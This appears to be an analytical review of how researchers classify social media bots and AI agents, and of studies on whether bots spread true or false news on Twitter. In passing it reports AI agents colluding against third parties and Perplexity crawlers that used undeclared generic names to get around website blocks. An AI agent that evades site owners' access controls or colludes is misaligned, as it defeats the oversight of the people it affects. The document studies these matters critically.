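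For the same reason, though, you can't tell much from an account's persona about whether it is helpful. One amplifier in the vaccine data, @CEPIvaccines, reposted messages from the UN and Gavi, a vaccine alliance, about fair access to vaccines. Bots that amplify hate speech have the same persona. The repeater in the data posted the same link to a news story about the Moderna vaccine more than three times, and Ng and Carley list spam as a bad use of that persona. Identifying helpful accounts therefore depends on how they separate good accounts from bad ones.

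### How they decide which bots are good

Ng and Carley judge a bot by its content and its interactions with other users. They write that good bots spread good content and promote positive emotions such as happiness, while bad bots spread bad content, sometimes link to disinformation sites, and promote negative emotions such as anger and fear. They judge interactions using BEND, a list of 16 tactics for influencing people and networks online. Good bots use constructive tactics, such as "build", which creates communities, and bad bots use destructive ones, such as "dismiss" and "distort".

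The emotional test is a poor guide to whether information helps people. An accurate tsunami warning should frighten people on the coast, while a false message that the danger has passed would reassure them, so a test based on emotion alone would favour the false message. Ng and Carley don't apply their general rule this strictly. They praise bots that warn of earthquakes and bad weather, and their detailed criteria mention emotion only for social influence bots. But anyone who automated the general rule would risk penalising urgent warnings.

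The test of tactics could create a similar problem for corrections. A bot that tells people to disregard a false earthquake prediction is dismissing a claim, and a program may be unable to distinguish this from dismissing a true one.

"Good content" is a bigger problem because Ng and Carley never define it independently. For twelve of the fifteen personas, the criteria separate good bots from bad ones only by whether their content is "good" or "bad" and whether they cite disinformation sources. A good news bot, for example, is a news bot with good content. Readers must decide whether "good" means accurate, useful, polite or politically acceptable, and these can conflict.

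Their examples suggest that "good" sometimes means politically acceptable. They list publicising the locations of protests as a bad use of announcer bots, although the locations may be accurate and protesters may want to know them. They list starting activism as a bad use of cyborgs, but raising citizens' concerns about government actions as a good use of synchronised bots. They also classify commercial uses inconsistently, listing constant product promotion as good and digital marketing for online shops as bad.

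It is easier to check whether an account cites disinformation sources, provided someone maintains a reliable list of them. This test can still miss hostile accounts, such as the Russian ones that posted ordinary local journalism. They would match the news persona and probably pass as good. Ng and Carley recognise that a harmless account can later turn hostile, and they recommend constantly monitoring accounts that switch back and forth.

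Some of the accounts in their examples may not be bots. The example tweet for information-correction bots, from @FactCheck, thanks someone for "terrific questions" and reports what several experts said in reply. The one for bridging bots introduces its author as a molecular biologist who studies viral diseases for a living. Both read as though a person wrote them. Ng's (2026) thesis defence slides, *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, give one set of detection results in which 13.0 per cent of accounts were correctly flagged bots and 13.3 per cent were wrongly flagged humans, so just over half of the accounts flagged as bots belonged to people. Another of Ng's detectors has an average accuracy of about 92 per cent, so the problem may be smaller, but a study of helpful bots still needs to avoid filling its sample with people.

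### Benefits of a separate class, and the problem of intent

Despite these faults, the proposals help researchers ask questions that are easy to miss when all bots are put in a single adversarial class. Researchers can, for instance, compare how quickly announcers post alerts, and judge a correction bot by how often its corrections are right. Ng's thesis describes bots as "not a homogeneous adversary" and argues that regulation can vary with an account's persona, content and behaviour. Ng and Carley give the example of a society that bans a bot for amplifying inaccurate information but allows one that tells people where to find clean water after a hurricane.

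Separate classes can also help researchers choose their tools. Meng, Wang and Peng, in *Navigating Ambiguities*, reviewed recent communication research and found that detection methods often didn't match the types of bots being studied. They propose recording a bot's intention, whether it coordinates with others and how it operates. A researcher who specified all three would at least notice when they were using a detector built for coordinated spam to study independent news bots.

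Intention is the hardest of these to record because outsiders can seldom observe it. Stieglitz and colleagues could rely on earlier papers' descriptions of each type of bot, but someone who meets an unfamiliar account has no such description. Oentaryo's volunteers judged accounts by their posts, McBride and colleagues used their own judgement, and Ng and Carley used content and interactions in place of intention. Ng's thesis lists capturing intent as a future direction.

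Sun and colleagues used votes from Reddit users, who judged whether a contribution was helpful and didn't need to know what the operator wanted. This approach works well for a bot that converts units or moderates a forum, since users can see the result, but less well for claims that readers can't check.

Knowing an operator's intention still wouldn't be enough to class an account as helpful, as the well-meant deletions during the Mayotte earthquakes showed. A classification that classes accounts as "benign" by their operators' motives needs to record separately whether their information is accurate and whether it helps anyone.

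The class for helpful accounts is most reliable when operators identify themselves. The adversarial view and this one disagree less about such accounts than their different terms suggest. They disagree more about accounts that hide their operators and post content that looks harmless. A defender can restrict such an account without deciding what its operator wants, but a researcher who has only the labels "benign" and "malicious" has to guess the operator's intent.

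## The view that agents should be described by properties, not sorted into good and bad

In a third approach, researchers record what they can observe about an account or agent, such as how far software controls it and what it can do. They leave the operator's intent out of the classification, so nobody has to guess it. Whoever uses the record then decides whether the account or agent is welcome.

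### Defining bots by automation

Cresci and colleagues take this approach when they define bots by automation alone. By that definition, @LastQuake and a spam bot are both bots, and calling them bots doesn't imply that either operator did anything wrong. Researchers who disagree about whether a campaign's bots are malicious can still agree on which accounts to count.

A clear definition also makes it easier to test detectors fairly. Cresci and colleagues object to evaluations whose definition of "bot" differs from the detector's. In one evaluation, critics tested a widely used detector on the accounts of Nobel laureates and members of the US Congress. Teams of social media managers usually run such accounts with dedicated software. A high score for a senator's account may be correct if "bot" is defined by partial automation, but it is an error if the definition requires deception.

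The criterion is less objective in practice than it sounds. Outsiders can rarely see how an operator runs an account, and researchers haven't agreed how much automation makes an account a bot. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether someone who schedules posts with TweetDeck, a tool for managing Twitter accounts, counts as a cyborg, and whether a BBC account that posts automatically with occasional human oversight is a bot. They also note that detectors learn from examples labelled by people, who are not very good at recognising bots.

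People could settle most disputes about automation by checking the operator's records, but those records wouldn't show whether @OEFTracker's daily "Yes" about the war in Afghanistan was a public service or propaganda.

### How vague definitions mislead policy

Gorwa and Guilbeault trace the confusion about bots to the 1990s, when an early book on them grouped together web crawlers, chatbots and simple agents in online games. Security researchers later used "bot" for a computer that malware had taken over. After the 2016 US election, journalists wrote about "Russian bots", although some of the accounts were run by hand. A law against automated accounts would not cover people paid to post.

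Vague definitions are also easy to abuse. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that some governments had begun to call dissidents "bots" or "trolls". They warn that a platform with a loose enough definition could remove almost any account whose politics it disliked.

They don't offer a definitive list of types. Instead, they recommend asking three questions about any bot:

- **Structure:** How does it work? It may follow a fixed script or learn from conversations, and a person may or may not supervise it. Some supposed bots involve no software at all.
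- **Function:** What can it do? It may hold conversations or only broadcast, and it may identify itself as a bot or impersonate a person.
- **Use:** What is it for, and what effect does it have on society?

Describing bots by their properties helps policymakers choose a remedy. Most Twitter bots on sale at the time seemed to rely on the platform's API, the interface through which outside programs post. Tightening access to the API would have stopped many of them. But it could also have stopped bots that researchers built to help activists in Latin America organise against corruption, because hostile and helpful bots can have the same structure.

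For this reason, Gorwa and Guilbeault think describing the technology is not enough. They treat the question about use as an ethical one and consider it probably the most important for policy. Their framework includes both description and judgement but keeps them separate.

### Four dimensions of an AI agent

The problem of definition has come up again with AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles, warns that a poor definition may lead policymakers to the wrong approach. Singapore's governance framework for agents, released in January 2026, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

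Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identified four properties that agents have to different degrees. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity is how difficult and many-sided an agent's goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The person or group that directs the agent is its principal.

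Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Goal complexity and generality have similar scales.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Cannot perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Performs one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
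| 2 | Performs a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Performs most tasks; the principal contributes to critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works in most domains of human thought |
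| 5 | Performs all tasks without oversight | Also creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Performs every human cognitive task |

An agent's efficacy level depends on how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters. In a simulated environment, such as a computer game, operators can often undo what the agent does. In a mediated one, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly.

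| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent's levels on the four dimensions make up its "agentic profile". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car level 4 for autonomy, because it drives without human control but can ask remote staff for help in unusual cases. It also gets level 4 for efficacy, because it moves through real traffic and its actions are hard or impossible to undo. Its goal complexity is 4, because it must plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. Its generality is only 2, because all its tasks are part of driving. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for generality but only 2 for autonomy and efficacy. A single score for how "agentic" a system is would not show this difference.

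The profile is meant to help regulators match safeguards to an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an agent with level 1 autonomy may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They also recommend reassessing agents regularly, because new tools, added memory or a much larger audience can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model doesn't change.

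### A reposting script and a fact-checking agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel didn't rate social media accounts, but their scales can be applied to two simple cases. One is a script that reposts every headline from a news outlet. The other is an AI agent that finds misleading posts, looks up evidence and drafts corrections, which its operator approves before publication.

| Dimension | Reposting script | Fact-checking agent |
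|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Goal complexity | 1 | 3 |
| Generality | 1 | 2 |

The script performs one task for one goal, while the agent has to break its goal into steps, such as identifying the claim, finding sources and writing the correction. Both affect the outside world mainly through their readers, so their environment is mediated. The agent's efficacy depends largely on how many people see its corrections and act on them.

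Some of these ratings are debatable. A low autonomy level fits the script better than level 5, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish systems that carry out predefined steps from those that act independently. Still, the script could run for years without anyone checking it, which sounds like level 5. Reposts can also influence a platform's ranking software before anyone reads them, and none of the three environments quite covers this kind of direct effect on other software.

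A more serious limitation is that the agent's profile doesn't change if the operator instructs the agent to write persuasive but false corrections. It still uses the same model and tools, works through the same steps and reaches the same readers. The script's profile also stays the same if the operator switches it from a reliable outlet to one that invents stories. The profiles can help a platform decide how closely to supervise either account, but they leave out three things that matter for accounts that spread information.

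One property is whom the agent serves. The framework includes a principal, who directs the agent, but the principal isn't always the person who benefits. The seismological centre directs @LastQuake, but the account mostly serves members of the public who have just felt an earthquake.

The dimensions also omit whether an agent publishes, amplifies, corrects or confirms the information other people receive. Efficacy measures the size of an agent's effect, so a correction and a falsehood with equal influence get the same level.

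Finally, no level depends on whether the agent says it is automated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention identification only as part of the infrastructure that agents may need. Disclosure is the easiest of the three properties to record, since anyone can see a label on a profile. To judge accuracy, someone has to check a sample of posts, and finding out whom an account serves may require knowing who runs it.

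### Risks that arise between agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify the ways in which groups of agents can fail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are among the report's 44 authors. It describes three kinds of failure:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left some better off and none worse off.
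- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

None of these requires a hostile agent. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules and another on Indian ones, then simulated an ambulance approaching from behind. The US-trained copy had learned to move right and the Indian-trained copy to move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

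The report also lists seven factors that can contribute to such failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't.
- **Network effects:** a small change in some agents or their connections greatly alters how the group behaves.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or users' choices, favours undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
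- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make credible promises, or they make harmful threats credible.
- **Emergent agency:** a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents make new attacks possible and have new weaknesses.

Network effects matter most for accurate information. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as in a humorous tone or for teenagers, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

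GPT-3.5 is an old model, so newer ones may preserve more information. Some of the wrong answers may also come from details that a rewrite left out rather than falsehoods it added. Even so, no agent in the chain was trying to mislead anyone, and the loss built up over many steps, so a profile of any one agent would not reveal it.

The classification has no category for an agent that benefits third parties. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they "almost entirely neglect" the benefits of multi-agent systems, which is reasonable in a report on risks. Helpful agents appear in their discussion of remedies, where AI systems mediate disputes, monitor agreements or watch for security threats. In the definition of collusion, third parties are harmed by other agents' cooperation. An agent that corrects false reports could therefore be discussed as a possible remedy, or classified if something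 went wrong, but the classification does not cover its ordinary successful work.

### What the AI Agent Index records

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first public database of AI agents in use, which recorded their components, applications and safety practices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) revised the database to cover fewer agents in more depth. It has 45 fields for each of 30 agents and describes them as they were on 31 December 2025.

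The Index comes close to describing agents without judging them. Staufer and colleagues told annotators to prefer concrete findings to interpretations. Annotators wrote "None" only when they had confirmed that a feature was absent, and "None found" when they could find no public information. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and only 37 of the 1,350 entries had discrepancies that needed resolving. This suggests people can largely agree on such descriptions, although reviewing an existing entry is an easier test of agreement than having two people fill it in separately.

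Staufer and colleagues drew partly on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions to choose agents for the Index. An agent needs at least intermediate autonomy, the ability to make at least three tool calls on its own, and the power to change things on a computer. The reposting script would fail these tests. The fact-checking agent might pass them, but the Index would still exclude it because it is built for a single domain. The Index also requires signs of wide influence, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

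Several fields concern people other than an agent's users. One records whether the agent identifies itself to them as AI, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions leave out. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents identify themselves this way by default. Another field records whether an agent obeys website owners' instructions about which pages programs may visit, and a third lists known incidents and vulnerabilities.

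No field in the Index records whether an agent benefits anyone besides its customers. The "Safety, Evaluation & Impact" category covers safeguards, tests, capabilities and incidents. If a developer advertises a public service, annotators could record it under "advertised use", but readers cannot consistently compare agents on this point.

The Index also relies on public documents, and developers' documents don't always match what their agents do. For example, Perplexity publishes the names its web crawlers use, but the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names to avoid blocks. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where they came from.

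### Can a description guide a moderator?

A list of an account's properties isn't enough for a moderator to decide whether to remove it. Gorwa and Guilbeault raise this objection themselves, arguing that "automation policies cannot operate without normative assumptions" about which bots a platform should allow.

Gorwa and Guilbeault give the example of ImpostorBuster, a Twitter bot built to combat antisemitism and hate speech. Twitter removed it but left up the accounts it was trying to counter. Twitter didn't explain why, but they think users who wanted the bot gone probably reported it, and an automatic system then removed it for breaking a technical rule, such as a limit on how often accounts may post. If so, the system may have described the bot's behaviour correctly and still made a bad decision.

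One reply is that people with different purposes need different verdicts but can use the same description. Suppose fifty labelled accounts repost everything a health ministry publishes within a second. A platform's spam team may want to limit them, a public health researcher may count them as useful amplification, and an election regulator may want to know who pays for them. All three need to know how many accounts there are, how quickly they post and who runs them. If the record contained only the word "benign", each would have to investigate the accounts again.

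Moderators can also put their judgement into rules based on these descriptions. A platform might let labelled accounts with a verified operator post more often than others. People could debate that rule in public, and moderators could apply it without guessing each operator's motives. But a rule can only use properties that someone has recorded. A rule based on posting frequency and user reports would still remove ImpostorBuster, because neither property shows what the bot posted or whom it posted about.

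Choosing what to record also involves judgement. The AI Agent Index has a field for known incidents but none for benefits to the public, so someone using it to compare agents will find more evidence of harm than of help, even if every entry is correct.

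## Did bots help true news spread on Twitter?

The best-known study of true and false news on Twitter recorded whether an account was automated and whether the story it shared was true, but not what the account's operator wanted. That study and the ones that followed cover only Twitter between 2008 and 2021, when most bots followed scripts.

### How the study traced 126,000 cascades

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared how stories spread when they had been judged true or false by six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org. When two of these organisations had checked the same rumour, they agreed 95 to 98 per cent of the time.

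The researchers found the stories on Twitter by looking for replies that linked to one of the six sites. If someone replied to a rumour with a link to a fact-check of it, the researchers used that fact-check's verdict. They then collected the original tweet, other tweets containing the same link, picture or text, and every retweet of them.

*The spread of true and false news online* (2018) grouped retweets into cascades, each an unbroken chain of retweets that starts from one original tweet. If ten people post the same rumour independently and nobody retweets them, that makes ten cascades of size one. The final data contained about 126,000 cascades, which about 3 million people tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times. The paper's supplement lists 82,605 false cascades, 24,409 true ones and 19,287 that mixed the two. They came from 2,448 rumours, of which 490 were true, and date from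 October 2008 to December 2016.

Vosoughi and colleagues measured four things about each cascade. Size is the number of users in it, depth is the length of its longest chain of retweets, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of users:

v = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of users and dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between users i and j. If three people all retweet the same account, the structural virality is 1.5. If each retweets the person before, it is about 1.67. Higher values mean a story spread from person to person rather than through one large audience.

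False stories spread further, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones in every category of news. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of retweet chains of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The odds that a user would retweet a false story were 1.7 times as high as for a true one, even allowing for the original account's age, activity, followers and verified status.

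Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that novelty is part of the reason. False rumours differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the retweets. Fact-checkers might pick unusual rumours, so three students judged the accuracy of another 169 rumours that none of the six organisations had checked. The difference between true and false stories was nearly the same among these.

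The researchers wanted to study contested claims, so they excluded every original tweet that linked directly to a fact-checking site. A helpful bot that posted links to fact-checks would therefore have contributed nothing to the results for true news.

### Taking the bots out and putting them back

The researchers used BotOrNot, an early version of Botometer, and counted any account that scored 0.5 or more as a bot. The tool flagged 13.2 per cent of accounts, including 14.0 per cent of those in false cascades and 10.0 per cent of those in true ones. The researchers excluded these accounts from their main analysis, then added them back and compared the results.

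True and false news both spread further when bots were included in the analysis. Removing bots cut the reported measure of size by 26 per cent for false news and 24 per cent for true news. For both, depth fell by 21 per cent and structural virality by 9 per cent. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that bots had accelerated true and false news "roughly equally", and that false news spread further because people were more likely to share it.

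They repeated the test with lower thresholds, with a second detector designed to find spammers, and after removing every cascade started by a bot. The table shows how much cascade size fell each time. Its last two columns convert the reported averages into numbers of users.

| What the researchers removed | Accounts flagged | Reported fall, false | Reported fall, true | Fall in users, false | Fall in users, true |
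|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts scoring 0.5 or more | 13.2% | 26% | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| The same accounts and all cascades they started | 13.2% | 43% | 40% | 34% | 20% |
| Accounts scoring 0.4 or more | 27% | 58% | 44% | 43% | 22% |
| Accounts scoring 0.3 or more | 54% | 67% | 52% | 48% | 26% |
| Accounts flagged by the second detector | 11.1% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 19% |

The conversion is needed because the reported percentages are falls in the average logarithm of size. Researchers often use logarithms for data like these, since a few enormous cascades would dominate an ordinary average. On this scale a cascade of one user counts as 0, one of ten users as 1 and one of a hundred as 2. Removing the bots lowered the average for false news from 0.419 to 0.313, which means that the typical false cascade shrank from about 2.6 users to 2.1. The typical true cascade shrank from about 1.8 to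 1.5. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which the researchers also use in their graphs of speed.)

In numbers of users, then, bots helped false news more than true news in all five tests. "Roughly equally" fairly describes the logarithms in the main test, but it obscures this difference. Speed showed the same pattern. Without the cascades that bots had started, false news spread 19 per cent more slowly and true news 11 per cent more slowly. These differences are uncertain, because there were few true rumours and the estimates for them have wide margins of error. Removing bots also removed some cascades, so the averages before and after don't cover quite the same ones.

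The finding that true news lost reach in every test is more secure. The flagged accounts, whether or not they were bots, were passing on true stories as well as false ones.

The lower thresholds also weaken the claim that people, rather than bots, explain why false news spread further. At a threshold of 0.3, the typical false cascade had 1.4 users and the typical true one 1.3, so most of the difference had disappeared. Vosoughi and colleagues write that their findings still hold at this threshold, and the remaining difference was statistically significant. But this threshold classifies 54 per cent of the accounts as bots, which is hard to believe, so the test may have removed many of the people who shared the most false news.

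### An equal boost can still widen the gap

Suppose that, without bots, a true story would reach 1,000 people and a false one 1,700. If bots boost both equally, by 20 per cent, the true story reaches 1,200 people and the false one 2,040. The false story still reaches 1.7 times as many people, but the gap grows from 700 to 840.

Whether that counts as harm depends on whether one is worried about the share of news that is true or the number of people who see false news. True news still makes up about 37 per cent of what people see, but 340 more people have seen the false story and only 200 more have seen the true one. A platform that removed every bot would prevent those 340 people from seeing the false story, but also prevent 200 from seeing the true one. It could do better only by identifying which bots were spreading which story.

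Vosoughi and colleagues drew the modest policy lesson that attempts to contain misinformation shouldn't focus exclusively on bots, but should also try to change people's behaviour, for example by labelling posts. News coverage was blunter. The subheading of MIT's own announcement, MIT News' *Study*, said that humans, not bots, were "primarily responsible" for the spread of misleading information.

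Twitter funded the research and supplied the data, and Roy was the company's chief media scientist from 2013 to 2017. Witnesses before the US Congress had been blaming bots for spreading false news, so a result that shifted attention from bots to people was convenient for Twitter. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the researchers offered their code and data to anyone who wanted to check it.

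### A different result for low-credibility articles

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. The researchers, who had helped to build Botometer, collected 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 low-credibility websites and 1.1 million linking to articles from fact-checking organisations, all posted between May 2016 and March 2017.

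The researchers rated the credibility of each source rather than each article because nobody could check 389,569 articles individually. To test this shortcut, they read two samples of 50 articles and could verify fewer than 15 per cent of them. The list of websites included satirical ones such as *The Onion*, but excluding *The Onion* made no difference to the analyses of the most viral articles.

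They then took a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one low-credibility article. Botometer labelled 54 of the 915 accounts it could assess (6 per cent) as bots, and these posted 31 per cent of the sample's tweets linking to low-credibility articles. Among the 961 most active sharers, 33 per cent were bots. Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared, and often mentioned users with many followers, presumably so that those users would pass the link on. People retweeted low-credibility articles from bots as often as from other people.

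The researchers also compared the number of tweets by likely bots, B, with the number by likely humans, H. The relationship can be written roughly as

H ∝ Bᵏ

For fact-checks, human tweets rose in proportion to bot tweets (k = 1), so an article with twice as many bot tweets had about twice as many human ones. For low-credibility articles, human tweets rose faster than bot tweets (k > 1). Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that bots amplified low-credibility articles, but not fact-checks, among people.

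This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If human tweets rise faster than bot tweets, bots must account for a smaller share of tweets about the most popular articles, which is what the researchers found. The same pattern would appear if bots gave every article a modest boost and people then spread the most exciting ones on their own. Bots' early activity is consistent with their having caused the sharing, but nobody ran an experiment in which bots promoted some articles and not others.

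Bots posted only 4 of the 598 fact-check tweets in the sample (0.7 per cent), and the researchers describe bots as having ignored fact-checks. But every account in the sample had shared a low-credibility article, so a bot that posted only fact-checks could not have been included. The larger data set didn't have this restriction, and bots there also posted a smaller share of the tweets linking to fact-checks than of those linking to low-credibility articles. Fact-checks are also an unusual kind of accurate content, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary reliable news.

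### Why the two studies can both be right

Shao and colleagues say their findings don't contradict those of Vosoughi's team, partly because Vosoughi's team studied only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, while most of the articles in Shao's data had never been checked. Bots may behave differently with the many minor articles that fact-checkers never look at.

The other reason is that bots can amplify an article by posting a link that a person has already shared. In the 2018 study, such a post would start a new cascade rather than enlarge the original one. A bot that posted the same link a hundred times would create a hundred small cascades, and the average cascade size wouldn't show how widely the bot had spread the link.

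The supplement to the 2018 study allows a partial check of this second reason. The full data had 101,179 false cascades and 28,985 true ones. After the researchers removed the cascades that bots had started, 73,294 false and 22,121 true ones remained. Bots had therefore started about 28 per cent of the false cascades and 24 per cent of the true ones. False news had a small advantage on this measure too, but bots also started thousands of cascades of true stories.

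Both studies' results make sense if different operators were promoting different things. Some bots could be the main promoters of certain junk websites, as Shao and colleagues found, while others passed on whatever was in the news.

Pew Research Center (2018) used Botometer to study tweets that linked to popular websites over six weeks in summer 2017, and estimated that bots had posted about two-thirds of them. This suggests that low-credibility articles were only part of what bots shared, though a popular website isn't necessarily accurate.

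### Bots that shared credible sources during the pandemic

Xu and Sasahara (2021), in *Characterizing the roles of bots on Twitter during the COVID-19 infodemic*, came closer to counting bots that spread reliable information. They started with 280 million English tweets about the coronavirus, posted between February and May 2020, and selected those about the World Health Organization (WHO), Donald Trump, and two subjects of conspiracy theories, 5G and Bill Gates.

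They called a user credible on a topic if the user had retweeted links to credible websites and none to non-credible ones, and non-credible if the reverse was true. They treated any account with a Botometer score of at least 0.54 as a bot, using the version of the score that estimates whether it is fully automated.

| Topic | Credible bots, share of labelled users | Non-credible bots, share of labelled users |
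|---|---|---|
| WHO | 19.7% | No more than 3.8% (all non-credible users) |
| Trump | 23.5% | 3.2% |
| 5G | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Bill Gates | 18.0% | 6.0% |

Credible bots outnumbered non-credible ones on every topic, even on 5G and Bill Gates. On 5G, credible bots tended to share articles that called the theory a conspiracy and explained why it was false, while non-credible bots shared articles connecting 5G with Wuhan.

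However, other users retweeted the average non-credible bot more often than the average credible one. Xu and Sasahara call the non-credible bots "parasitic" because they gathered around well-known right-wing accounts and repeated their posts. Credible bots could still have received more retweets in total than non-credible ones, since they were three to seven times as numerous on the topics where a comparison is possible. People received more retweets than either kind of bot.

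Xu and Sasahara listed only 32 credible domains, including the journals *Nature* and *Science*, but 893 non-credible ones. A bot that shared only accurate reports from local newspapers would have no label unless its newspapers were among the 32, so the researchers probably undercounted credible bots. But a bot could also count as credible after sharing one listed newspaper and a lot of nonsense from websites on neither list. The counts therefore depend heavily on which websites were listed.

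The label also applied to one topic at a time, so a bot could be credible on the WHO and non-credible on Bill Gates. Twitter had suspended some accounts before the researchers could score them, which probably removed a larger share of the hostile bots than of the other bots.

The "credible" bots were not necessarily pro-social. They often retweeted Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump as well as *The Washington Post*. Some may have been using reliable newspapers to campaign for a politician. Xu and Sasahara labelled what the bots shared, and the operators' purposes remain unknown.

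Two smaller studies had somewhat similar results. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter*, labelled 22 per cent of accounts as bots and found that their posts focused more on public health news, while people wrote more about their own health and daily lives. The researchers suggest that posting so much news made the bots seem authoritative, which could help a health agency or an impostor.

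Ruiz-Núñez, Segado-Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks*, studied Spanish-language hashtags for and against vaccination. Bots using the pro-vaccination hashtag received an average of 125 likes and retweets, compared with 24 for those using the anti-vaccination one. But the anti-vaccination bots had a potential audience almost a hundred times larger, calculated from numbers of tweets and followers. The paper reports 404 bots in the pro-vaccination network in its abstract, but 162 in its results section. About half of the messages from the pro-vaccination bots were mainly political, so these accounts are doubtful examples of bots that spread accurate health information.

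### What if many of the bots were people?

All these studies relied on Botometer or its predecessor, so errors in the tool could affect all of them. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer on accounts that people could classify easily. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament. Many of the bots came from Botwiki, a directory of creative bots, and most of these openly identified themselves as bots. The researchers also included accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled, and recorded each account's score daily for three months.

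They then calculated how Botometer would perform on 100,000 accounts, of which 15 per cent were bots. With a threshold of 0.76, which some earlier studies had used, it would flag about 5,100 accounts, of which roughly 3,000 would be bots and 2,100 would be people. It would miss the other 12,000 bots.

The result for self-declared bots is particularly relevant to helpful automation. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined the English-language bots, mostly from Botwiki, with German politicians, the tool missed about 90 per cent of the bots at the same threshold. A person could recognise most of them from their profiles, but the tool had been trained largely on spam bots. About 27 per cent of these bots also scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

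These error rates don't apply directly to the 2018 study, which used an earlier version of the tool and a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more people as bots. Still, the study's "bot-free" data probably contained some bots, and openly helpful ones may have been among the most likely to be missed.

Such errors would also make the effects of bots on true and false news look more alike than they were. Suppose that a group of real bots increased the reach of false news by 30 per cent and of true news by 10 per cent, while an equally large group of ordinary people increased both by 20 per cent. If half of the flagged accounts were ordinary people, the researchers would measure effects of about 25 and 15 per cent, and the difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10. If the detector picked accounts at random, the two effects would probably look much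 the same, whatever the real bots had done.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) go further in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and report that they couldn't find a single bot among them. They conclude that such studies had investigated only false positives and other errors of the detection method. If they are right, we can learn nothing about the good or bad effects of automation from the research on Twitter.

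Part of this result comes from their definition, which covers only automated accounts that malicious actors run to manipulate public opinion. They could find none of these even if other automated accounts were present.

Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, object to the rest of the argument. They write that Gallwitz and Kreil ignored many earlier evaluations of bot detectors and tried to reproduce one study with a different detection model. Gallwitz and Kreil were the critics who tested Botometer on Nobel laureates and members of Congress, whose accounts may be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already checked for automation among the 27 German politicians whom Botometer flagged. Only one showed any sign of it, a link that copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

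Both sides recommend that researchers check a sample of flagged accounts by hand. Xu and Sasahara did this for 200 accounts, and their two reviewers showed substantial agreement about which were bots. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the reviewers were right.

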